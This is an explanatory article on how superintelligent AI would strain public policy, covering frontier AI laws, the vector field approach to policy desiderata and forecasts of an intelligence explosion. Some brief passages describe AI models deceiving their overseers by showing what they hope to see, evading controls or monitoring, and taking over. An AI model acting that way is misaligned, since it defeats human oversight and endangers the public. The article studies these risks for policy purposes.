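# Policy problems specific to superintelligent AI

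## Superintelligence and the scope of current AI policy

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across nearly all fields, including scientific research. As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets this definition. A small literature examines what governments would have to do if one did. Its central text is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), in which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which problems such systems would create for policymakers and how those problems would differ from the ones AI already causes. For the sake of the analysis, they assume rather than argue that superintelligence is likely this century, and they invite doubters to treat the result as an intellectual exercise.

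Their own definition of superintelligence is "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" that can also bring about revolutionary technological and economic change much faster than people are used to. Because the intelligence must be general, chess programs don't qualify. They have outplayed every human for about twenty years, but they can do nothing else.

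Human-level general AI, often called AGI, falls between present systems and superintelligence in capability. It would do roughly what a competent person can do in nearly every kind of mental work. That alone would radically change the economy, and the scenario that Bostrom and colleagues describe starts at this level, with cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including research. A superintelligence would also do work that no team of human experts could do, and perhaps work that no such team could check.

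The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second, much looser official use. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, confirms the order and quotes its definition. It is the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That deadline passed in late November, and Giella,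 writing on 6 December, still gives only the existing AI definition. The order covers non-statutory documents, so it changes no law, and legislators who want to restrict superintelligence in the older sense have to define it themselves.

AI is already better than any human at some kinds of research. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. By December 2026, AI had solved open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

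These achievements do not amount to superintelligence. AlphaFold performs one task, and olympiad problems have known answers, whereas superintelligence is defined as superiority in nearly every field, including choosing which research is worth doing. Giella still describes superintelligence as hypothetical, but also reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is coming soon. Because people in his position expect it, legislatures can hardly dismiss the subject as science fiction.

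*Alignment*, a recurring idea in writing on superintelligence, means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers don't write a modern model's goals into it directly. They train a large network on text and then on tasks, rewarding the outputs they like, and the network develops whatever internal habits earned the reward. Those habits can match the intended goal throughout training but depart from it in new situations. Developers can often notice this in a current model and retrain it, but a much more capable system might work out what its overseers hope to see and produce that instead. Bostrom and colleagues ask for techniques that make superintelligent AI behave as intended "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". The qualification matters because a developer in a hurry will skip a safety method that doubles its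 costs.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A system that is good enough at AI research designs a better system, which does the research faster, and the cycle repeats. Whether the cycle speeds up depends on the returns to research effort. If twice the effort yields systems more than twice as capable, each round takes less time. If new ideas get harder to find faster than the systems improve, or if experiments have to wait for chips, the rounds get longer and the growth fades. Forecasters disagree about which will happen. Bostrom and colleagues call an explosion plausible, and the worry for policy is that AI could go from about human level to far beyond it in less time than a parliament needs to pass a bill.

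### What current AI policy covers

Governments wrote their first AI policies for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose posts are promoted. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in Britain, for example, parliamentary committees in the late 2010s concentrated on bias, privacy and the market power of large technology companies, while ministers preferred to have existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own sectors. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of machines that far surpass human minds but set it aside, writing that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is typical of these early policies. It gives people the right not to be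 subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and certain laws.

Since 2025, American states have added rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat to the public is imminent (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

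New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; the first is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*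 (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers can already register, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The US federal government has mostly relied on persuasion. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. But Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order is not to be read as a licensing requirement. An earlier order, noted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, aims to limit what the states may do.

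The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

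AI policy also addresses hardware and weapons. The United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet, but governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

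### Four working assumptions

The triggers, deadlines and definitions in these rules reveal assumptions that no legislator wrote down. New York's Act is the most useful text for identifying them because it is recent, detailed and plainly written with dangerous AI in mind.

Lawmakers assume that harm can be observed and corrected. In New York, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Most of the listed incidents count only if someone has already been harmed. For example, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Reports then go to a state office, which recommends changes to the law. Aviation became safe this way, but the approach requires survivors who can investigate the accident and change the rules.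 Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of destruction from superintelligence, including human extinction, is "not very small", and nobody would be left to amend the law after extinction. The Act does require some precautions before harm occurs. Large developers must assess catastrophic risk before they release a model, and they must regularly send the state summaries of the risk from using their models internally.

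A second assumption is that **overseers can understand what they oversee**. The same Act has one reporting trigger that requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. This rule works well for models that deceive clumsily, but a model that deceived well would go unreported, and the regulator could not distinguish it from an honest one. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because the state office relies mainly on the developer's own assessment.

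The rules also assume that **institutions have time to respond**. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about eighteen months later. Developers must review their frameworks once a year, and the new office's first public report is due in January 2028. This is fast for lawmaking, but OpenAI took only eighteen months to get from GPT-4, in March 2023, to o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. International rules are slower still. Bostrom and colleagues note that well-considered international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to build, and the Geneva talks support this. In an intelligence explosion, several generations of systems could come and go between yearly reviews.

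Finally, current law assumes that **only humans hold rights and votes**. Companies also hold legal rights, but people own and direct them. New York's Act defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation and an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", and it measures a catastrophe in dead or injured people and lost property. Nothing that happens to a model counts as harm to the model. This is probably the right drafting for 2026, but it would be less obviously right if some future systems were digital minds, meaning minds running on computers whose interests may matter morally. Of the four assumptions, this one has the loosest tie to superintelligence, since a digital mind could matter morally without being especially clever. But a superintelligent economy could build such minds cheaply and in enormous numbers.

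Superintelligence may break each of these assumptions, though the first three could mostly hold if the transition is slow and well monitored. Current AI policy also overlaps with policy for superintelligence. A state law that names loss of control and requires a company to explain how it would catch a model circumventing oversight already addresses part of the problem, but with tools built for weaker systems.

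### Three senses of "specific"

Bostrom and colleagues look for circumstances that are unique to superintelligent AI or that appear with it "in unusual ways or to unusual degrees". This covers three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

A policy problem can be *new in kind*. For example, if digital minds could vote, one of them could copy itself a thousand times just before an election, and no electoral law has had to deal with a voter who can do that.

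The problem can also be an old one that is *far greater in degree*. Factories have always put their neighbours at risk, and the law deals with this mainly through liability and insurance. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. Her situation differs only in scale, but scale can make the usual remedies fail. An insurer pays the few who suffer a loss out of everyone else's premiums, which doesn't work when everyone suffers the loss at once.

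In the remaining sense, the problem is *familiar but has a different best answer*. World poverty is the clearest case. It makes little difference whether a poor state spends 0.1% of its income on foreign aid or nothing at all. If AI made a state extremely rich, the same 0.1% might give everybody on Earth an excellent quality of life, and giving nothing would then be the one serious mistake. Poverty is no stranger or worse in this example, but it has become cheap to end, so the sensible policy is different.

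Each type of claim needs different support. A claim that a problem is new is the easiest to refute because one good precedent is enough, and nuclear weapons and climate change are precedents for much of what people call unprecedented about AI. Someone who argues that a problem differs in degree has to identify the level at which an existing policy tool stops working. A claim that the best policy has changed depends on a calculation about a future economy, so it can be no more reliable than the growth assumptions behind it.

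## How a policy problem is shown to be specific to superintelligence

A change in the facts does not settle what a government should do about it. A libertarian and a socialist who agree that AI will make their country a hundred times richer can still disagree about who should get the money. Bostrom and colleagues wanted advice that both could use, so they ask which way superintelligence should push each view from its current position. They call this a *vector field approach*. They chose it over arguing for one political theory and deriving policies from it, or assuming several theories in turn and working out what follows from each.

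### From a scenario to a piece of advice

The procedure starts by assuming that cheap machines replace almost all human labour, which would also make economic growth many times faster. Bostrom and colleagues then look for the unusual conditions this would bring, which they call *special circumstances*. For example, wages have always been more equal than incomes from capital, such as shares and land. If machines replace workers, more of a country's income goes to the owners of capital, and wealth could become far more concentrated than it is today.

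Next, Bostrom and colleagues ask how the circumstance matters to people who already hold some political view. Someone who thinks that a sudden concentration of wealth breaks the social contract has more reason than usual to guard against it. So does someone who has no such principles but expects to be among the losers. Because both should shift in the same direction despite their different starting views, Bostrom and colleagues turn the shift into a *desideratum* (plural desiderata), which they call continuity. A desideratum is a quality that a policy should have more of because of the special circumstance.

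A desideratum is a correction to a view that someone already holds. A libertarian and a socialist can both follow it by moving in the same direction, but it doesn't specify where either should end up. The advice also applies to AI companies, investors and charities, since the paper counts their norms and agreements as part of governance.

### The formula f_Y(X)

The paper writes the revised weight as f_Y(X). X is the *baseline*, the weight a person gives to some aim under ordinary conditions, Y is the special circumstances, and f is the rule for turning the old weight into the new one. The paper's own example is economic equality. Whatever emphasis X you think states should give to equality now, you should want them to give it f_Y(X) under circumstances Y.

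In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map does for wind. Here each point is a possible political view, and its arrow shows which way and how far the special circumstances should move a person who holds that view. Bostrom and colleagues use the vector field as a metaphor and give no numbers. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. A libertarian, a centrist and a socialist rate the importance of economic equality at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10.

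| Illustrative rule | Libertarian (X = 2) | Centrist (X = 5) | Socialist (X = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added amount: f_Y(X) = X + 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Floor: f_Y(X) = X or 4, whichever is larger | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Redefinition: same weight, different aim | 2, now for equal ownership of AI | 5, now for equal ownership of AI | 8, now for equal ownership of AI |
| Lookup table: no common rule | 7 | 1 | 8 |

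With an **added amount**, all three raise their score by one point and disagree as much as before. They must all accept the reason for the change, which might be that very wide gaps in wealth would threaten public order. The reason must persuade even someone whose baseline is zero, because the rule moves that person to 1. An appeal to fairness can't do this, since it doesn't persuade people who don't care about fairness. Multiplication suits such appeals better, because f_Y(X) = 1.2X gives 2.4, 6 and 9.6 but leaves a zero at zero. Some of the paper's arguments are conditional in this way. Its case for sharing the benefits of AI, for instance, applies to an actor only to the extent that the actor's standards include fairness.

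A **floor** raises only the views below it, so the libertarian moves from 2 to 4 and the others do not change. This rule makes sense when resources are so plentiful that a small commitment achieves nearly everything and only a commitment of zero needs to be avoided.

**Redefinition** keeps the scores the same but changes what they apply to. If everyone can afford a comfortable life, gaps in consumption may matter less and gaps in the ownership of AI systems may matter more. Redefinition is harder to apply across political views than a change in score, because people who give equality the same score may want it for different reasons. A reader made this point in a comment on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, writing that if one person thinks mainly about material consumption and another about human dignity and relationships,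 the ways in which facts matter to them are "only tenuously related".

The last row is the failure case. Suppose the libertarian cares little about equality as such but fears concentrated power, which an AI economy could make much worse, and so moves to 7. The centrist wanted equality mainly to reduce poverty, which growth has now ended, and so drops to 1. The socialist values equality for its own sake and stays at 8. Each revision is sensible, but no rule connects them, so nobody could use them to work out the right revision for a fourth person who starts at 6. The function f has become a **lookup table**, a list of answers with one entry per view. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the analyst would then have to go back to defending one theory or working through many.

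They reply that f has at least some interesting patterns, and the example suggests where to look for them. Two centrists who both start at 5 should move to different positions if one wants less poverty and the other wants less domination. The formula includes X but not the reason behind it, so it works best for things people want whatever their reasons, such as not being killed.

X has to be the weight that an aim gets in policy, which can rise while the underlying values stay the same. For example, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the country is rich enough, the planner legislates against it. The planner's concern for animals has not changed, but acting on it now costs almost nothing. Much of the approach's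 appeal is that nobody has to give up a value to accept its advice.

### The universalizability test

Bostrom and colleagues apply a *universalizability test*, in which they drop any advice that nobody would want everybody to follow. They do this because a pattern can hold from every point of view and still make terrible advice. For example, superintelligence might give country A a stronger reason than usual to harm country B, and B the same reason to harm A. The general lesson would then be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which neither country wants as a rule for both.

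The test excludes much ordinary strategic thinking. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a shorter list on behalf of the research institute RAND. It covers a sudden "wonder weapon", a shift in the global balance of power, AI that teaches non-experts to make dangerous weapons, AI that acts independently in world affairs, and instability caused by the race to develop AI. Mitre drew up the list with American security in mind, and advised the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon. If every government took that advice, it would intensify the race that is also on the list. It could still be good advice for the United States, which can't assume that its rivals will show restraint, but the vector field approach isn't designed to produce advice for one country's security.

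The test is lenient in other respects, because advice can pass without being good for everyone. If the transition shuffled wealth at random, people who are now poor would gain on average, so continuity is not obviously in their interest. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people who favour redistribution on principle usually want smaller gaps between rich and poor, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich. That is probably true of most egalitarians, but it gives a poor person without those principles no reason to want continuity.

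### Thirteen circumstances and twelve desiderata

Bostrom and colleagues sort their results under four headings. Efficiency concerns the total amount of good the transition produces, and allocation concerns who gets it. Population covers the creation of new beings, especially digital minds, and process covers how people make the decisions.

| Heading | Special circumstance | Desideratum |
|---|---|---|
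| Efficiency | Technological opportunity: growth could go much further, much faster | Expeditious progress: reach safe superintelligence, and bring its benefits soon |
| Efficiency | AI risk: AI could destroy humanity | AI safety: affordable methods for making AI behave as intended, and caution in using it |
| Efficiency | Possibility of catastrophic global coordination failures: rivals race, or cheap doomsday weapons spread | Conditional stabilization: drastic measures are available if only they would avert catastrophe |
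| Efficiency | Reducing turbulence: change outruns institutions | Non-turbulence: political systems adapt and keep order |
| Allocation | Risk externalities: people bear a risk they never accepted | Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Allocation | Reshuffling: wealth and power concentrate or change hands | Continuity: no needlessly large shifts in wealth and power |
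| Allocation | Veil of ignorance: nobody yet knows who will win | Continuity: enough stability for people to strike deals and set up safety nets beforehand |
| Allocation | Cornucopia: enormous wealth | Epsilon-magnanimity: aims that cost little to satisfy get at least a tiny share |
| Population | Interests of digital minds: some AI systems may be able to suffer | Mind crime prevention: little or no mistreatment of sentient digital minds |
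| Population | Population dynamics: digital minds could multiply very quickly | Population policy: coordination and foresight in creating new beings |
| Process | Epistemic challenge: the questions are new, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| Process | Pace: major events follow one another unusually fast | Speed and decisiveness, or the ability to slow developments down |
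| Process | Undermining: norms such as consent stop working as intended | Adaptability: rules and principles can change to fit |

The name "epsilon-magnanimity" comes from mathematicians' use of epsilon for a very small positive number. For allocation, the paper lists four circumstances and three desiderata but does not match them one to one, so the pairing above is based on its arguments.

Some of these aims conflict. Haste can make AI less safe. Conditional stabilization might require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, while continuity favours concentrating power no more than necessary. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a strong proposal would do well on all twelve. They don't specify how much of one aim to give up for another, and they could hardly do so without favouring some of the views they want to serve over others.

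A less obvious difficulty is that the right-hand column lists only aims that should get more weight. Weights are relative, so if twelve aims gain weight, others must lose it, and the table doesn't show which. Bostrom and colleagues give a few examples in a footnote, though a government deciding what to cut would need a much longer list. They suggest that AI research may have to give up some of the openness that scientists prize, and that even freedom of thought might need limits in the case of AI minds that could create a suffering being just by thinking about it in enough detail.

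### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cover much of the same ground but select their problems by size. They argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They call the most important developments of such a period *grand challenges*. A development qualifies if the choices people make about it raise or lower the expected value of all life that began on Earth by one part in a thousand or more. They measure this against the gap between two extremes, immediate painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome:

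change in expected value ÷ (value of the best civilisation − value of extinction) ≥ 0.001

One of their examples is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Suppose for simplicity that value is proportional to resources, the regime wastes its share, and everything else goes as well as possible. The seizure would then reduce value by 1% of the full range. A good policy that made the seizure ten percentage points less likely would be worth 0.1% of that range, which only just meets the threshold.

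The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Losing 1% of the future's value doesn't meet that definition, but it does count as a grand challenge. So does a stable global dictatorship, even if a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely, because most of the expected value is gone although the potential technically survives. People who value only the next few decades can also use the definition of a grand challenge, by applying its threshold to that period. Nobody can measure a thousandth of the future's value, so in practice the figure only indicates roughly how large a problem has to be.

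MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten headings:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- power-concentrating mechanisms
- value lock-in mechanisms
- AI agents and digital minds
- space governance
- new competitive pressures
- epistemic disruption
- abundance
- unknown unknowns

Most of these have a counterpart in the earlier table. Abundance, for example, is the same as cornucopia, and the competitive pressures include the races that Bostrom and colleagues list under coordination failures.

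MacAskill and Moorhouse give value lock-in much more attention than the earlier paper does. Human supporters of a regime can lose faith in it, but a government staffed by AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so its values might last indefinitely. Space governance is a larger addition. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that there are between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ reachable stars, but they use the figure to show how much there is to gain, which is a separate question from who may claim the stars. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first country or company to reach the resources beyond Earth could come to dominate everyone else without a fight.

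"Epistemic disruption" means damage to people's ability to find out what is true. The 2018 paper treats extremely persuasive AI mainly as a threat to consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know AI can argue for anything might stop listening to arguments, including good ones. Under their last heading, unknown unknowns, they admit that the developments they haven't imagined might outnumber the ones they have. But they have no heading for compensating people who never agreed to the risk.

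The two lists use different criteria. A grand challenge need not involve AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that society has faced such challenges before and would face more without an intelligence explosion. Nuclear weapons are one example. The explosion makes the challenges more urgent. The one-in-a-thousand threshold therefore identifies important problems, whereas Bostrom and colleagues look for problems whose importance changes. The threshold also requires a single scale of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse stipulate the correct one or, if there is no correct one, the one that people would prefer on reflection. Space governance easily meets the threshold on a scale that gives full weight to the distant future, but it may not on one that ignores everything after 2060.

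### How well the method holds up

Bostrom and colleagues say twice that their list may be incomplete, and its history supports this. The first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), already derived desiderata from distinctive features of the transition. But according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, it had a single desideratum, "responsibility and wisdom", in place of the three that the 2018 version lists under process. The notes call the reasoning careful but say it is unclear what share of the important desiderata the paper claimed to have caught. Without some idea of that share, a policymaker can use the table as a checklist of things to consider but can't treat a high score on it as proof of a good policy.

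The special circumstances are also assumptions. The paper's claims have the form "if Y, then f_Y(X)", and an argument of that form can be sound even if Y never happens. On reshuffling, for example, Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme concentration of wealth and power is more likely during the transition than at other times, not that it is likely, and they add that they can't fully justify even this. Someone who doubts that a circumstance will arise could discount its effect according to how likely they think it is. If the centrist gives Y one chance in five, and Y would raise the weight on equality from 5 to 6, the probability-weighted average is 5.2.

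An average like this only makes sense for policies that governments have to choose in advance. If they can wait to see whether Y happens, it is better to stay at 5 and have a plan ready for 6. To tell these cases apart, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a problem will arise before superintelligence can help with it, and whether the chance to solve it will be gone by then. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, so work on them has to start early. They think preparing for nanotechnology can mostly wait, because it would probably come late in the process, when better advice would be available.

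The hardest objection concerns differences of degree. Philosophers had a similar argument about computers. Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, asked whether the ethical issues computers raise are just old ones "in a new guise". Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, proposed a strict test. An issue is unique to computing if computers are essential to it, it exploits a property unique to them, and it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. To apply the test, one looks for a case that involves another machine and gives moral intuitions that carry over to the computer case. In 1989 a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C. collapsed because its count of the days since 1900 had become too large for the space reserved for it. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but the car keeps going, so Maner rejected the analogy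 and called the problem unique.

Problems that computers merely make worse do not qualify, and a similar rule for superintelligence would remove much of the table. The LessWrong notes reach a related conclusion, as their writer expects the allocation and process sections to apply to any technological revolution, including the agricultural and industrial ones.

For policy, though, this standard is too strict. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) points out that the Internet's ability to connect people cheaply over any distance was largely a quantitative change, since people could already write letters or telephone. It still caused problems for the courts, one of which had to decide whether a California company could be sued in Pennsylvania because people there could use its website. According to a discussion of Calo's article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging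 Technologies, a technology deserves special legal treatment if its spread would require systemic legal changes to preserve, or to displace, an existing balance of values. This is close to f_Y(X), because the values can stay fixed while the rules change to serve them. A difference in degree is therefore enough if it makes an existing rule fail, but Bostrom and colleagues seldom say at what point that would happen.

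Two rows of the table show how much this matters, and *population dynamics* has the better claim to be new in kind. Maner had already listed perfect copying among the unique properties of computers, because a thief can take a program without depriving its owner of anything. Digital minds would extend that property to persons, and possibly to voters. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a human precedent, in which a group with many children and stable values could also come to outvote its neighbours. The precedent is weak because children take many years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents, whereas a copy might vote at once and in the same way as the original. Overpopulation is an old fear that differs here only in degree, but the paper identifies a policy that would fail. States can afford to support any child whose parents fail to provide for it because people can only have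 so many children. If minds could copy themselves at will, the best policy would have to change, and some control over their creation looks hard to avoid.

The case for *technological opportunity* is weaker. Steam power and electricity also made countries richer, so the only possible difference in kind is that ageing might cease to limit human life soon after superintelligence arrives, which Bostrom and colleagues consider plausible. Growth many times faster than today's would be a large difference in degree, but they name no existing policy that would fail because of it. The remaining claim is that the best policy changes and governments should care more than usual about reaching superintelligence soon. People will disagree about this because their circumstances and values differ. An old person who hopes to live long enough for the cures should want speed. Someone who cares mostly about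 the very long run loses little by waiting and may gain some safety. A footnote describes a third person, who cares little about distant years of life and might prefer to postpone superintelligence until near death because its arrival could be dangerous. All three could agree that safe superintelligence should come eventually, but on how soon, the rule f does little more than list a separate answer for each of them.

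## Assumptions about when superintelligence arrives and how fast change follows

People who write about superintelligence often fail to separate three assumptions: when it will arrive, how long it will take to develop from AI that matches human researchers, and how quickly everything else will then change, from factories and hospitals to armies. These assumptions can vary separately. Superintelligence could arrive as late as 2045 but only weeks after human-level AI. It could also arrive in 2029, and courts and hospitals might still need another thirty years to reorganise around it.

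Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until an AI system has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come before any visible upheaval. If people lost control of a system inside a data centre, the economy outside might look ordinary for months.

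| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Arrival date | How soon preparations must start, and which officials and companies will be in charge |
| Speed from human-level AI to superintelligence | Whether anyone notices a dangerous system in time, whether a small lead over rivals becomes decisive, whether governments can act between one generation of systems and the next |
| Speed of change in the wider world | Lost wages, concentration of wealth, new weapons, growth in the number of digital minds |

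Some problems depend on none of the three. If a digital mind can suffer, its suffering matters as much in a slow transition as in a fast one. People would also struggle to give informed consent to something they can't understand, even if the capability gap opened gradually.

### Forecasts from 2018 to late 2026

Bostrom and colleagues gave no date of their own, but in a footnote they cited surveys of machine learning researchers. Most respondents thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2050 in one survey and by 2060 in another, and gave superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. Given those forecasts, a government in 2018 could reasonably leave superintelligence to its successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that by February 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the first general AI system in mid-2030, though a system only had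 to pass a certain set of tests to count.

Many forecasters moved their dates again in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

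This is the best evidence yet that AI speeds up AI research, but it has several weak points. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that an intelligence explosion is one of the promises behind the AI boom.

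Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even more alarming forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*We could be 12 months away*, 2026). Patel had just changed his own mind. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, he hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

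| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
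| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | The same event as for Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The rows describe different events, so part of the spread comes from differences in definition. The forecasts also aren't independent, because most of the forecasters had just read the same report. Still, even Erdil's median is ten years before the earlier of the two survey dates in the 2018 paper.

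Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about how fast change will follow superintelligence than about when it will arrive. They differ most on the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, and each improvement helps produce the next until efficiency has risen by many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

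MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance that such a loop would keep accelerating once AI does the research. Their example of a loop that didn't is the Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful office photocopier. It saved researchers some trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier a little sooner, but the effect died out almost at once. They report that studies of several kinds of software usually find that doubling the research effort more than doubles performance, which lasting acceleration requires. But nobody has yet observed AI research running without human involvement.

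The AI Futures Project's record shows how much a forecast can move in a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that estimate to about 75% in the summer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) nevertheless moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before that, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large.

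A government can't plan around a date that unstable. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed argument about the speed of wider change, arguing for a century of technological progress in under ten years. That period begins soon after AI matches the combined research effort of human scientists. The argument doesn't depend on when that happens, so someone who accepts Erdil's dates can also accept it.

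They use a standard model from growth economics, which in its fuller version reads:

growth rate of technology = α × (C^γ × P^(1−γ))^λ × A^(−β)

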